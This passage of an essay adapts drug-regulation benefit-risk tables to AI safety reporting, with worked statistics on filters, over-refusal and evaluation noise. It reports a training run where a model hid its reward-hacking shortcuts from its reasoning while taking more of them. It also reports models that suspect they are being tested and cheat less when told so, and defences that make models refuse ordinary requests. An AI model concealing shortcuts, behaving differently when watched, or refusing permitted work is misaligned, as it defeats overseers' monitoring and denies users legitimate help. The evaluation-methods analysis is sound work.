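Readers also can't add up the harms to find how many patients were harmed, because the 34 or so extra events per 100 patients might have happened to 34 people or to half as many. The table doesn't show whether the patients who had these events were also the ones whose tumours shrank, which is one of the questions the FDA's guidance says its reviewers may consider. It gives no confidence intervals, so "about 8" could stand for a wide range.

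Finally, the formula assumes that each patient counts once. *Effective communication in benefit-risk assessment* reproduces a table for the multiple sclerosis drug natalizumab with 1,460 relapses per 1,000 patients on placebo and 467 on the drug. One person can relapse several times, so preventing 993 relapses per 1,000 patients doesn't mean that 993 people benefited. A long AI agent session can likewise contain several harmful actions, so evaluators have to report whether they are counting harmful actions or the sessions that contain them.

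### How the methods have fared

EMA tested its approach in late 2010 and early 2011 at five national agencies, each of which chose a drug it was then assessing. At each agency, four to six people spent a day with a facilitator choosing the effects that mattered and building a weighted model of the drug. The project team compiled the effects table afterwards, when it wrote up each session. The participants answered 20 questions about their agency's usual practice in the morning and the same questions about the modelling in the afternoon. Among the 19 who completed both questionnaires, the average rating was higher for the modelling on all 20 questions, by 1.12 points overall on a seven-point scale. The largest difference, 2.95 points, was for how easily one could test the effect of different perspectives on the result.

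This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence. The participants gave their opinions on the same day to the team that had run the workshop, there was no comparison group, and the agencies had picked drugs that seemed to suit the method. Nobody tested whether the decisions improved. The ratings also cover only the model and the facilitated discussion, not the table, which the team compiled later.

Perhaps more importantly, filling in a table exposes gaps in the agencies' reports. None of the reports summarised the effects of each option in one place, and many didn't define their measures precisely. For two of the drugs, the team had to search the web to find out exactly what three of the benefits meant. The assessors knew these things from experience, but an outsider reading their reports would not.

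Regulators' published assessments are still inconsistent. Keyter, Salek and colleagues (2020), in *Can Standardisation of the Public Assessment Report Improve Benefit-Risk Communication?*, compared reports by the Australian, Canadian, European and US agencies on three new drugs. Only the European reports had an effects table, and only they had a section on the relative importance of the effects. But when Zafiropoulos, Pignatti and colleagues (2025), in *A model structure for describing uncertainties in benefit-risk assessment*, reviewed 64 European assessments of cancer drugs, they found 263 uncertainties and no consistent way of describing them.

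A good reporting format can't make up for poor evidence. *Communication of anticancer drug benefits and related uncertainties to patients and clinicians* examined 32 approved uses of cancer drugs in Europe. At approval, only nine had evidence that patients lived longer or better. The other 23 rested on substitute measures such as tumour response. EMA's assessors had raised doubts about the evidence of benefit for 31 of the 32, and for eight they couldn't agree that the benefits outweighed the risks. The assessments did record those doubts, so outsiders could count them.

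This information may not reach the people who need it. FDA reviews can run to hundreds of pages, and according to *Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System*, most of what the agency's benefit-risk assessments contain never appears on drug labels. AI system cards, the long documents that laboratories publish with new models, could easily have the same problem.

CIOMS brought together more than forty people from regulators, companies and universities for its 2025 report. They recommend a structured framework for every assessment, supplemented by numerical models in complex cases. They note that few of the many available numerical methods are widely used. In 1998, an earlier CIOMS group wrote that there was no accepted general method for calculating a benefit-risk ratio. The field has since settled on tables and written reasons, which AI laboratories should probably consider before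 relying on a formula for their own trade-offs.

### What trial papers should say about harms

Most doctors see only the published paper on a trial, not the full company data that regulators see. The main standard for reporting randomised trials in such papers is CONSORT. It has had an extension on harms since 2004, and a revised version, CONSORT Harms 2022, adds the same requirements to the main checklist.

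The guideline asks researchers to define each adverse event and explain how and when they looked for it. They should give the number of events and the number of patients at risk in every group, by type and severity. They should also report how many people stopped treatment because of harm, and discuss benefits and harms together.

Drug researchers who ask every patient about a list of symptoms find more symptoms than those who wait for patients to complain. Similarly, a laboratory that attacks its own model will find more harmful answers than one that counts user reports. Harm rates from these two methods don't belong in the same row of a table.

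The 2004 text also warns against common practices such as using vague phrases like "generally well tolerated", lumping all adverse events into one total, and leaving out events below a chosen frequency. AI reports can make each of these mistakes. Suppose a laboratory tests 12 kinds of harmful request and reports an average harmful compliance rate of 3%. The model might comply with 3% of requests of every kind, or with 1% for eleven kinds and 25% for the twelfth. The average is the same in both cases, but they call for very different decisions.

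### How far the comparison with AI holds

The layout of the effects table would work for AI almost unchanged, with configurations in place of doses and the baseline in place of the placebo. The FDA's row on current treatments also has a close counterpart in what people can already do with other tools. That row would include Anthropic's check on whether less capable models could find the same software vulnerabilities as Fable 5.

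AI evaluators have an advantage over drug researchers because they can give both configurations exactly the same prompts. Many drug trials compare different groups of people, and even when the same patients take the drug and the placebo in turn, their condition may change between treatments.

The biggest difficulty is that regulators approve a drug for a stated use in a defined population, and a general-purpose model has neither. The same model writes software, explains medical results and drafts contracts, and, as with Fable 5, one filter can burden some users far more than others. A single verdict that "the benefits outweigh the risks" is therefore close to meaningless. A laboratory can instead fill in a separate table for each of the model's main uses. A deployer's position is much closer to a drug regulator's. A hospital that wants a model to summarise patient records, for example, knows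 the task, the users and the alternatives.

FDA may refuse a drug that would do more harm than good across the intended population, even if some patients would accept the risk. If it can identify the patients who stand to benefit most, it can approve the drug for them alone. Anthropic did something similar when it lifted some of Mythos 5's safeguards for approved organisations. A report on such a decision needs a separate table for the restricted group, because both the benefits and the chance of misuse are different for that group.

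The second difficulty is that the people an AI model harms may not be the people it benefits. A patient usually receives both the benefit and the harm of a drug, and can decide with a doctor whether to accept both. When someone uses an AI model to plan a cyberattack, the victims gain nothing and have no say. Drug regulators do consider third parties, though. For opioid painkillers, the FDA considers misuse, addiction, accidental exposure and overdose among patients and others. For vaccines and treatments for infectious disease, it considers transmission.

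Opioids also show how hard these effects are to predict. Manufacturers have made versions that are harder to abuse, but Eggers and colleagues point out that these can drive people to more dangerous illegal drugs such as fentanyl. A strict filter might likewise send a determined attacker to a model with weaker safeguards. The filter's harm rate would improve even though there were no fewer attacks, and a table covering only one product can't show this.

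The numbers needed to treat and to harm have a related problem when used for AI filters. A drug trial measures benefits and harms in the same treated patients. A filter's benefits and harms come from different requests, the harmful and harmless ones it stops, so the ratio between them depends on how common each kind is. The imaginary filter described earlier stopped 18 of 20 harmful requests and 49 of 980 harmless ones, or just under 3 harmless requests for each harmful one. If only 2 of the 1,000 requests had been harmful, a filter with the same error rates would have stopped about 28 harmless requests for each harmful one. Anyone who reports such a ratio therefore has to state the assumed mix of requests.

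Attackers also adapt to defenses, whereas a drug's side effects don't change when a company learns to prevent some of them. A 1% success rate for known attacks may be out of date as soon as someone finds a new attack. Reports of a harm rate under attack should therefore give the date of the test and describe the attack methods and effort used, much as trial reports under CONSORT should describe how researchers looked for adverse events.

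AI systems also change quickly. A drug remains the same substance throughout EMA's 210-day assessment, whereas Anthropic changed Fable 5's safeguards in June 2026 and again in August. CIOMS advises regulators to reassess a drug whenever important new information appears. For AI, this would mean updating the table every time the configuration changes, which is only practical if the table is short.

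Finally, drug regulation and AI evaluation differ in who fills in the table. A drug company runs the trials, but the regulator reviews the data and writes its own assessment, including doubts that the company would prefer not to publicize. AI laboratories mostly assess their own models. They can use the same columns as the regulators now, but a developer's account of the uncertainties deserves less trust than one written by someone with no stake in the release.

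## Choosing what to compare and filling the table

Every benefit and drawback in an effects table is a difference between two columns, so what a reader can learn from the table depends largely on which columns it has. Drug regulators compare doses with a placebo or an existing treatment. An AI developer needs at least four columns: the configuration it proposes to release, the same system without the new safeguard, the previous release, and a simpler alternative, such as a few extra lines in the system prompt.

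### Four columns

Imagine a developer that has trained a new model and built a filter for it. The figures here are invented.

| Option | Tasks solved | Harmful compliance | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous release | 68% | 7% | 3% |
| New model, no filter | 81% | 13% | 2% |
| New model, longer system prompt | 80% | 6% | 4% |
| New model, new filter (proposed) | 77% | 5% | 9% |

The proposed configuration's task success rate is 9 points higher than the previous release's, and its harmful compliance rate is 2 points lower. Only over-refusal is worse. A launch post would probably use this comparison, and it is the right one for a customer deciding whether to upgrade, but it combines the effects of the new model and the new filter. Comparing the proposed configuration with the same model without the filter isolates the filter's effect. The filter reduces harmful compliance by 8 points,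 but it also reduces capability by 4 points and increases over-refusal by 7 points.

The system prompt achieves most of the same reduction with little effect on capability or over-refusal. Compared with the system prompt, the filter lowers harmful compliance by 1 more point, but it also lowers capability by 3 points and raises over-refusal by 5. The developer may still prefer the filter, perhaps because it holds up better under attack, but then the table should include a row for that advantage.

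The column for the model without the safeguard matters even when nobody would release that version. In *When LLM Defenses Backfire*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 11 defences against jailbreaks on six small open models. With no defence, one model, Qwen2-7B, accepted 15% of a set of about 200 harmful requests. Four of the defences raised that figure by between 3.5 and 4.1 percentage points, which is only seven or eight more requests and could be chance. Still, anyone who had only ranked the defences against each other would not have seen that some of them might be making the model less safe.

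A column must not mix results from different configurations, and neither should a report's capability and safety chapters. Without a defence, Qwen2-7B solves 80% of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. With a defence called Self-Defend, it accepts only 0.5% of the harmful requests but solves only 50% of the problems. Putting the 80% and the 0.5% in the same column would hide that drop. The same mistake is easy to make with reasoning effort, for example by quoting a capability score at maximum effort and a harm rate at the default setting.

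### Results before and after safeguards

A filter is easy to switch off for a test, but safety training is harder to remove because developers may train a model to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests at the same time, leaving no earlier version without the refusals. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, say that the developer then has to make a "helpful-only" version for testing. They accept that someone could steal this version and propose strict limits on who can use it.

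Their main interest is in dangerous capabilities, such as knowledge that would help someone build a chemical weapon. Results without safeguards estimate what an attacker could get by stealing the model or finding a jailbreak. Results with safeguards show how often the released system helps someone who asks. Bowen and colleagues describe four possible combinations:

| | Reliably refuses dangerous requests | Often answers them |
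|---|---|---|
| **No dangerous capability found** | Probably safe, even if anyone can download the model | May be safe to release, but the developer needs better safeguards before its next model |
| **Dangerous capability found** | May be safe if the developer keeps control of the model and protects it from theft | Not fit for any release until the safeguards improve |

A reader who has only one of the two results knows the row or the column but not the cell. A model that refuses every dangerous request could belong in either cell on the left, and models in those two cells need very different security.

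Bowen and colleagues surveyed company reports and found that most didn't give test results both before and after safeguards. OpenAI was the exception, with detailed results at both stages for its model o1. Anthropic tested "low-refusal" versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 but didn't define how often these still refused, and it gave no results for the versions it released. Google gave results for the released version of Gemini 1.5 but not for a low-refusal version, and it noted that refusals had become more frequent but didn't give a rate. Meta summed up its tests of Llama 3.1 for chemical, biological and nuclear risks in one sentence and didn't specify which version it tested. Alibaba published a brief test of Qwen's refusals, and DeepSeek published no safety tests.

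Outside evaluators couldn't fill the gap because they mostly had access only to the released versions. All these models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the survey is a poor guide to what the same companies publish now, but it shows how easily a report can leave out half of the comparison.

Bowen and colleagues then tested their scheme on four models. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so as a stand-in they used about 400 multiple-choice questions from WMDP-Chem, a test of knowledge related to chemical weapons, because models almost never refuse to answer them. For the other half of the comparison, they had GPT-4o rewrite the questions as open-ended requests, kept the 39 that a safety filter classed as unsafe, and used an AI grader to judge whether each model complied.

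| Model | Correct on multiple-choice questions | Dangerous requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 70–75% | 10–15% |
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 10–15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 10–15% |

If more than 60% correct counts as a dangerous capability, GPT-4o falls in the worst cell, and OpenAI would have to improve its safeguards before any release. Claude and Gemini fall in the best cell and might be safe even for anyone to download. If the limit is 80%, none of the four models has a dangerous capability, and GPT-4o may be fit for release even though the model itself hasn't changed. Bowen and colleagues say in their summary of the work, *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025), that their limits of 60% for accuracy and 20% for compliance are arbitrary and only illustrate the method.

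The measurements are also rough. With 39 requests, each answer is worth 2.6 percentage points, so "10–15%" means four to six answers. Knowing the right option on a chemistry test also falls far short of being able to make a weapon. Still, there is some support for using multiple-choice accuracy as a stand-in. When Bowen and colleagues retrained open Llama 3 models to stop refusing, accuracy held up while refusals fell sharply.

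The case study is slightly at odds with one of the paper's recommendations. Bowen and colleagues ask companies, at a minimum, to state publicly whether a model crosses a capability threshold and to give the full figures confidentially to government bodies. But a reader who learned only that GPT-4o was "below the threshold" couldn't tell that a different and equally defensible threshold would reverse the verdict. If security really rules out publishing a figure, the company can at least publish the threshold and its reasons for choosing it.

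A report on a trade-off needs results both with and without safeguards, because the benefit of a safeguard is the difference between the two. One objection is that a developer needs only one good argument that its system is safe, so a model that can't do anything dangerous needn't be tested for refusals. Bowen and colleagues answer that refusal rates show whether the safeguards will be ready for a more capable model, and that results without safeguards help people prepare for when the safeguards fail. The second draft of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI explicitly asked for a comparison of results with and without safeguards, although Bowen and colleagues warned that later drafts might drop it.

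### Choosing the rows before seeing the results

The developer should write down the rows of the table, with the exact test behind each one, before running any tests. Otherwise it can choose tests that favor its product, possibly without noticing.

The 11-defence study shows how much room there is. Zhang and colleagues measured over-refusal on two sets of harmless prompts. XSTest contains prompts with alarming words in them, while the Open Assistant set contains ordinary requests from real users. These are the shares that Gemma-2-9B, a small open model from Google, refused outright:

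| Harmless prompts | No defence | Self-Defend | Perplexity filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 6.4% | 53.2% | 16.8% |
| Open Assistant | 2.8% | 14.6% | 44.5% |

The table needs rows for both XSTest and Open Assistant, because they represent different users. On XSTest, the perplexity filter refuses about a third as many harmless requests as Self-Defend, and on Open Assistant that ratio is roughly reversed. Someone selling either defense could therefore report only the dataset that favors it. Zhang and colleagues conclude that over-refusal is consistently worse on XSTest, but for the perplexity filter it is worse on Open Assistant, on all six models.

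If a developer discovers a harm that wasn't on its list during testing, it should add a row for that harm and mark the row as a late addition. It should also say which rows it dropped, if any, and why.

Each row should also measure the harm itself, or something that can't improve while the harm gets worse. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a case at Google where this went wrong. In one training run, Google accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking is when a model finds a way to score well without doing the task as intended. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

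| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Open discussion of shortcuts (frequency of hacking-related words) | down 61% |
| Features of the solutions associated with shortcuts | up 26% |
| Share of shortcuts taken without mentioning them | from 11.2% to 36.4% |

A monitoring team that counted mentions of cheating would have reported a large improvement, even though the solutions showed signs of more cheating than before. Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and 126 at the end, an increase in line with the solution features. It would then have taken 11 without mentioning them at the start and 46 at the end. The number it did mention would have fallen only from 89 to 80, so the word count exaggerated even that drop.

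In a comparable run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions, but weaker evidence that it caused the 26% rise, since a model may learn more shortcuts in any training run of this kind. The run was also small, and Google didn't use it for any released model. Google cites the case as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

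When choosing rows, it helps to ask what the safeguard acts on directly. The penalty acted on words in the reasoning, so a count of those words was the one measure almost certain to improve. A row that measures shortcuts has to be based on the finished work, for example on people checking whether a program does what its tests were supposed to establish. For the same reason, the number of requests a filter blocks is a bad measure of the harm it prevents.

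### A filled table for two defences

Self-Defend reduced the share of harmful requests that Gemma accepted from 11.06% to zero. With the defense, however, Gemma also refused more than half of XSTest's harmless prompts. The average request grew from 37 tokens to 156, while the average answer grew only from 360 to 378. Tokens are the word fragments that models read and write, and providers usually charge by the token.

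Zhang and colleagues tested accuracy on only three of the six models, and Gemma was not one of them, so its accuracy cells should be marked "not reported". If they were filled with another model's figures, the table would again describe a system that nobody tested. The full table uses Qwen2-7B because it has results for every row.

| Effect | Test | No defence | Self-Defend | Perplexity filter | Main uncertainty |
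|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Lower is better* | | | | | |
| Harmful requests accepted | XSTest, unsafe prompts | 15.0% | 0.5% | 14.0% | Plain requests, no jailbreaks |
| Harmless requests refused, alarming wording | XSTest, safe prompts | 8.0% | 52.4% | 18.4% | Real users rarely write such prompts |
| Harmless requests refused, ordinary wording | Open Assistant | 1.6% | 36.6% | 43.3% | An AI model labelled the answers |
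| Tokens read per request | Open Assistant | 51 | 160 | 60 | Depends on length of requests |
| Tokens written per request | Open Assistant | 355 | 348 | 391 | Treatment of refused requests unclear |
| *Higher is better* | | | | | |
| School mathematics | GSM8K | 80% | 50% | 80% | Refusals may count as wrong answers |
| Following instructions | IFEval | 54% | 27% | 53% | Strict or lenient scoring not stated |
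| Health questions | MMLU-Pro | 49% | 11% | 49% | Refusals may count as wrong answers |
| Law questions | MMLU-Pro | 31% | 27% | 31% | Refusals may count as wrong answers |

The refusal rows count only full refusals. Zhang and colleagues also report partial refusals, but they seem to count them differently for different models. For Phi-3.5 with one of the defences, the full refusal rate is 40.2% and the partial rate is 70.9%. These add up to more than 100%, so the partial rate must include full refusals. For Gemma with Self-Defend, the partial rate is 3.2% and the full rate is 53.2%, so the partial rate can't include full refusals. A one-line definition of partial refusals in the table would have prevented the problem.

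Self-Defend stops nearly all the harmful requests that Qwen2-7B would otherwise accept, but it also makes the model refuse over a third of ordinary requests and lose 30 points in school mathematics, 27 in following instructions and 38 on health questions. Some of the lost points probably reflect the same tendency to refuse. The model scores 11% on the health questions, which is about what guessing would give, since MMLU-Pro questions have up to ten options. The defence seems unlikely to have removed the model's medical knowledge. More likely, the model refused many of the questions or answered in a format that the scoring couldn't read. A developer could separate refusals from lost ability by adding a row for accuracy on the questions the model answered.

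The perplexity filter has the opposite profile. Accuracy is almost the same as without a defence, but the filter blocks 43% of ordinary requests. The accuracy tests use different text from these requests, and the filter evidently lets most of that text through. A reader who saw only the accuracy rows would think the filter had no downside.

The defence also barely reduced the share of harmful requests accepted, which fell by one percentage point on Qwen2-7B and from 11.06% to 11.00% on Gemma. Gemma accepted 22 harmful requests both times, and the percentage changed only because the first total was one request short. Zhang and colleagues still recommend simple rule-based defences such as this one as often the "safest default" for general-purpose assistants. That advice is hard to justify, since an assistant that refused four in ten ordinary requests would quickly lose its users.

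The harm row is the weakest in the table. Both defences are meant to stop jailbreaks, but Zhang and colleagues measured harm with plain requests that make no attempt to get around the safeguards. The perplexity filter could do much better against jailbreaks than it does here, and Self-Defend could do worse. Following the rule about measuring the harm itself would mean adding a row for jailbreaks, with "not reported" in all three columns.

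In the row for tokens written, the average rose from 355 to 391 with the perplexity filter, even though the system refused 43% of requests and refusals are short, which should have lowered the average. The averages may leave out refused requests. If so, the row shows tokens per answer rather than per request, a distinction that a company needs to know about when estimating its bill.

Cost rows are worth having even so. SmoothLLM, another of the 11 defences, raised the average output of Llama-3.1-8B from 504 tokens to 3,016 and made it about six times slower. The share of harmful requests accepted fell from 7.5% to 7.0%, which is one request in 200. (Again, this defence may do better against jailbreaks.)

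One model's results cannot be used for another. With Self-Defend, Llama-3.1-8B kept its score of 81% in school mathematics and refused only 4.4% of ordinary requests, while Mistral-7B fell from 55% to 1% in mathematics and refused 67.7% of requests. A reader told that Self-Defend lowers mathematics scores by 30 points would badly overestimate the loss for Llama and underestimate it for Mistral. All six models are small and work in English, and Zhang and colleagues caution that larger commercial systems may behave differently. A deployer therefore has to fill in the table with results from its own system, and this study is more useful for choosing the rows than for supplying the numbers.

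### Counting joint outcomes

Even a complete table of separate rates leaves out something that matters for agents. When an agent carries out a task, the same run can succeed or fail and can also be safe or harmful. Suppose 80% of runs succeed and 80% are safe. How many are both? It could be anything from 60% to 80%. The 20% that fail and the 20% that do harm might be the same runs, which leaves 80% without any problem, or they might be entirely different runs, which leaves 60%. In general:

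*success rate + safe rate − 100% ≤ share of runs that are both ≤ the smaller of the two rates*

If the figure on the left is negative, the lower limit is zero. Multiplying the two rates gives 64%, but that is correct only if success and safety are unrelated, which there is little reason to expect. An agent that misunderstands a task may well both fail and do damage, while one that cuts corners may succeed because it took a risk.

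Here are 100 runs by each of two imaginary agents:

| Outcome of the run | Agent X | Agent Y |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds without harm | 80 | 60 |
| Fails without harm | 0 | 20 |
| Succeeds but does harm | 0 | 20 |
| Fails and does harm | 20 | 0 |

Agents X and Y both have a success rate of 80% and a safe rate of 80%, so an ordinary effects table would show them as identical, but they would be very different to work with. X does harm only in runs that fail, so its user knows that a completed task did no harm. With Y, a quarter of the successful runs did some harm, and the user might not find out.

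Separate averages for safety and success can't show whether a safeguard helped overall. If a safeguard raises the safe rate from 80% to 90% and lowers the success rate from 80% to 75%, the share of runs that are both safe and successful could have risen or fallen by as much as 15 points. That share was between 60% and 80% before the safeguard and is between 65% and 75% with it.

Clinical researchers have the same problem. *A patient-centric paradigm and tool for clinical research* (Hamasaki, He and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example of 100 patients who take a drug. It works for 50 of them, and 50 have a side effect that matters as much as the benefit. If the same 50 people have both, the drug leaves nobody better off. If they are different people, 50 patients benefit without the side effect, and the drug is a good one provided that doctors can identify those patients. A trial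 that analyses benefit and harm separately would report 50% for each in both cases.

Their solution is called *desirability of outcome ranking*, or DOOR. Before analysing the results, researchers sort the possible outcomes for a patient into categories ranked from best to worst. They then put each patient in one category and compare the two groups. Hamasaki and colleagues find that three to six categories usually work well. They suggest basing the ranking on surveys of patients and doctors, and advise against picking components that favour one treatment.

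They apply it to a trial of two antibiotics for serious urinary infections, with 374 patients in each group. An "event" is a treatment failure, an infectious complication or a serious side effect.

| Outcome | Doripenem | Levofloxacin |
|---|---|---|
| Alive, no events | 263 | 253 |
| Alive, one event | 93 | 111 |
| Alive, two events | 16 | 9 |
| Alive, three events | 1 | 1 |
| Died | 1 | 0 |

The separate results favor different drugs. Treatment failed in 21.7% of patients on doripenem and 30.2% on levofloxacin, but doripenem had more infectious complications (6.1% against 1.3%) and more serious side effects (6.7% against 3.7%). In the joint table, which combines these outcomes for each patient, slightly more patients on doripenem than on levofloxacin had no events, and slightly more had two.

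To summarise such a table, researchers compare every patient in one group with every patient in the other:

*DOOR probability = (pairs where the first patient did better + half of the ties) ÷ all pairs*

This trial has 374 × 374 = 139,876 pairs. The patient on doripenem did better in 32,769 of them, and 77,007 were ties, which gives a probability of about 51%. A randomly chosen patient on doripenem was therefore about as likely to do better than one on levofloxacin as to do worse. Hamasaki and colleagues warn that 50% doesn't mean the two sets of outcomes are the same, so the counts have to appear alongside the probability.

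An AI laboratory could use this method with runs in place of patients. If a harmless success ranks highest and a harmful failure lowest, Agent X has a 56% probability of coming out ahead of Agent Y, whichever way the two middle outcomes are ordered. But this calculation uses only the order of the outcomes, not how far apart they are. Hamasaki and colleagues offer a second method, partial credit, that accounts for those distances. The best outcome scores 100, the worst scores 0, and the researchers assign grades to those in between.

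Agent X then averages 80 whatever the two middle grades are. Agent Y averages 60 plus a fifth of their sum, so it beats X when they add up to more than 100. Someone who gives 80 to a harmless failure and 30 to a harmful success would choose Y, by 82 to 80. Someone who gives them 60 and 10 would choose X, by 80 to 74. A company using the agent to draft reports and one using it to move money could reasonably disagree about those grades. If the developer publishes the four counts, each company can apply its own grades.

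The method works only where benefit and harm can occur in the same run, so it suits agents better than filters. The data for agents often exist already. Plaut's study of safety training, for instance, scored every attempt for both helpfulness and safety. Anyone with such scores can produce the joint table without running new tests.

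## Stating uncertainty and who bears the cost

Every figure in an effects table is an estimate. It depends on how many prompts the evaluators used, who judged the answers and whether the system behaved as it would in real use. It is also usually an average over people who fare very differently.

Few reports deal with even the first of these. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of research on AI evaluation and safety, cites a review of 445 benchmark articles in which only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

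### Intervals on the difference

A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated tests. For a trade-off, the most useful interval is the one around the difference between two configurations.

Take the invented filter that lowered the share of tasks solved from 81% to 77%, and suppose the developer ran the same 1,000 tasks with and without it. The separate intervals are 78.6–83.4% and 74.4–79.6%. They overlap, so a reader might conclude that the filter made no real difference. But the developer can also count the tasks whose result changed. Say the model solved 55 tasks only without the filter ("lost") and 15 only with it ("gained"):

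*difference = (lost − gained) ÷ n*

*95% interval = difference ± 1.96 × √(lost + gained − (lost − gained)² ÷ n) ÷ n*

The loss is 4 points, with an interval of 2.4 to 5.6 when the results are paired by task. If the developer had used two unrelated sets of 1,000 tasks, the interval would run from 0.4 to 7.6. Pairing only requires the developer to keep the result for each task.

Safety tests tend to be much smaller than this. *Position* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2026), a critique of noise in safety evaluations, reports that common datasets contain only 100 to 500 harmful prompts and that some papers use as few as 40. If an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 prompts, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from about 42% to 58%. Two equally good defences could therefore differ by ten percentage points in such a test.

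### When nothing harmful happens

An observed harm rate of zero also needs a confidence interval. If the true rate of harm is *p*, the chance of seeing no harm in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3 ÷ *n*. So after *n* trials with no harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ *n*, at 95% confidence (the *rule of three*).

| Harmful requests tested, none answered | Rate could be as high as | Harmful answers per million such requests |
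|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |

Both tests would appear in a report as "0%".

The 21-model audit by Al Hasan and Biswas gives 95% intervals, which is better than most, but prints "0.00 ± 0.00" for the five models that answered none of OR-Bench's toxic prompts. The usual formula gives a zero-width interval whenever the count is zero. Judging by the other intervals, there were about 655 toxic prompts, so each of the five could have a true rate as high as 0.46%. That is higher than the measured rates of Qwen-2.5-7B (0.16%) and Llama-3-8B (0.30%), so the test can't show that the five are safer than those two.

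Reports should give counts as well as percentages. XSTest has 250 harmless and 200 harmful prompts, but the audit's XSTest rates only make sense as shares of all 450 prompts. If so, DeepSeek-R1-7B's harmful compliance rate, listed as 12.44%, would be 56 of the 200 harmful prompts, or 28%, close to its 29.71% on OR-Bench. Readers would have noticed the problem if the audit had listed "56 of 200" next to "12.44%".

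The rule of three also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the requests people will make. Ten thousand rewordings of 100 prompts provide far less evidence than 10,000 independent trials. An attacker will look for requests that work, so the limit is weak evidence about attacks that nobody tried.

### Why small tests find benefits and miss harms

Capability tests usually produce plenty of successes and failures, while serious harms are rare. A developer needs about 1,600 tasks per configuration to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the success rate from 81% to 77%, even without pairing results by task. It needs about 23,500 runs per configuration to have the same chance of detecting that a harm has doubled from 0.1% to 0.2% of runs. A developer that uses 2,000 runs per configuration for both will probably detect the change in capability but miss the change in harm.

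Suppose an agent does something harmful in 4 of 2,000 runs before an update and in 7 of 2,000 afterwards. The increase is 0.15 percentage points, with an interval of roughly −0.17 to 0.47. The developer can truthfully write that it found "no significant increase in harm", but the data are also consistent with a harm rate more than three times the old one. With ten times as many runs and the same rates, the interval would narrow to 0.05 to 0.25, and the increase would be clear.

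A better approach is to decide before the test how large an increase would be unacceptable, and then report whether the interval rules it out. If the limit here were 0.2 points, neither test would rule out an increase that large, and the developer wouldn't know from the smaller one whether the increase was acceptable.

For a claim about models in general, the sample size is the number of models, not the number of prompts. Ulurmak and Kurban compared capability with resistance to 100 repeated attacks in ten models, and report that the interval for the correlation spans zero. Their published scores give a correlation of about 0.23, with an interval of roughly −0.47 to 0.75, so more capable models could be easier to attack, harder to attack or neither.

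Even that interval is too narrow, because it treats the scores as exact. Ulurmak and Kurban mark 13 of the 70 basic scores as estimates, and they list a directly reported source for the repeated-attack score of only two of the ten models. They call the exercise illustrative, and it would be a mistake to cite it as evidence for or against a trade-off.

### Who judged the answers

Confidence intervals don't cover errors in the measurement itself. Al Hasan and Biswas had two AI models, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen-2.5-32B, label every answer. This is how well the judges agreed:

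| Measure | Correlation between judges | Llama-3.1-8B, first judge | Llama-3.1-8B, second judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-refusal | 0.990 | 8.61% | 8.71% |
| Harmful compliance | 0.356 | 0.11% | 1.12% |

On ToxiGen, a set of prompts about demographic groups, the second judge found ten times as much harmful compliance as the first. The published interval for the first judge's rate is ±0.02 points, so a reader who trusted it would greatly overestimate how precisely the rate is known.

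Refusals are easy to recognise. The judges disagreed mostly about answers with partial disclaimers or indirect help, where it is less clear what counts as harmful. This matters for trade-offs because safety training often adds disclaimers. If a judge is lenient towards them, a model can appear safer when only its style has changed. When harm is rare, even a small error rate can exceed the true harm rate. For example, a judge that wrongly flags 1% of acceptable answers will give a harm rate of 1% for a model that does no harm.

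A human check helps if the report describes it clearly. One of the two researchers inspected 50 cases in which the judges had disagreed, and sided with the first judge in 47 and the second in 41. These add up to 88, although the researcher could agree with at most one judge in each case. Perhaps the researcher counted refusals and harmless answers as the same label. Until that is clear, readers can't use the check to decide which judge to believe, so it is sensible to report the harm rate under both.

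Details of the test software can matter as much as the judge. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG, an automated jailbreak method, against Llama-3.1-8B, varying the prompt format, the characters the attack could use and the model's numerical precision among settings that a careful researcher might choose. The attack's success rate ranged from 71% to 85%, and fell to 47% when they left out the system message. The results for a defence tested with one setup could easily differ by 14 points from a baseline taken from someone else's paper because of these details alone.

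### Models that suspect a test

A safety measurement is useful only if the system behaves in the test as it would in use. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026) reports that in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended.

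A model may suspect that it is being tested without acting on that suspicion. But if it shows suspicion in most runs, the evaluation provides very little evidence about how it behaves when it suspects nothing. At a rate of 96%, only 40 of 1,000 runs would show no sign of suspicion. Even if all 40 were harmless, the rule of three would give an approximate 95% upper bound of 7.5% on the harm rate in such runs, however low the overall harm rate was.

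Suspicion can also inflate a comparison between two models. A small experiment by peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, used a task designed to tempt models into cheating. In some runs, the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. These are the shares of runs in which each model took a shortcut:

| Prompt | Fable 5.1 | Fable 5.2 | Apparent improvement |
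|---|---|---|---|
| Says it is a benchmark | 53% | 7% | 46 points |
| Doesn't say so | 57% | 34% | 23 points |

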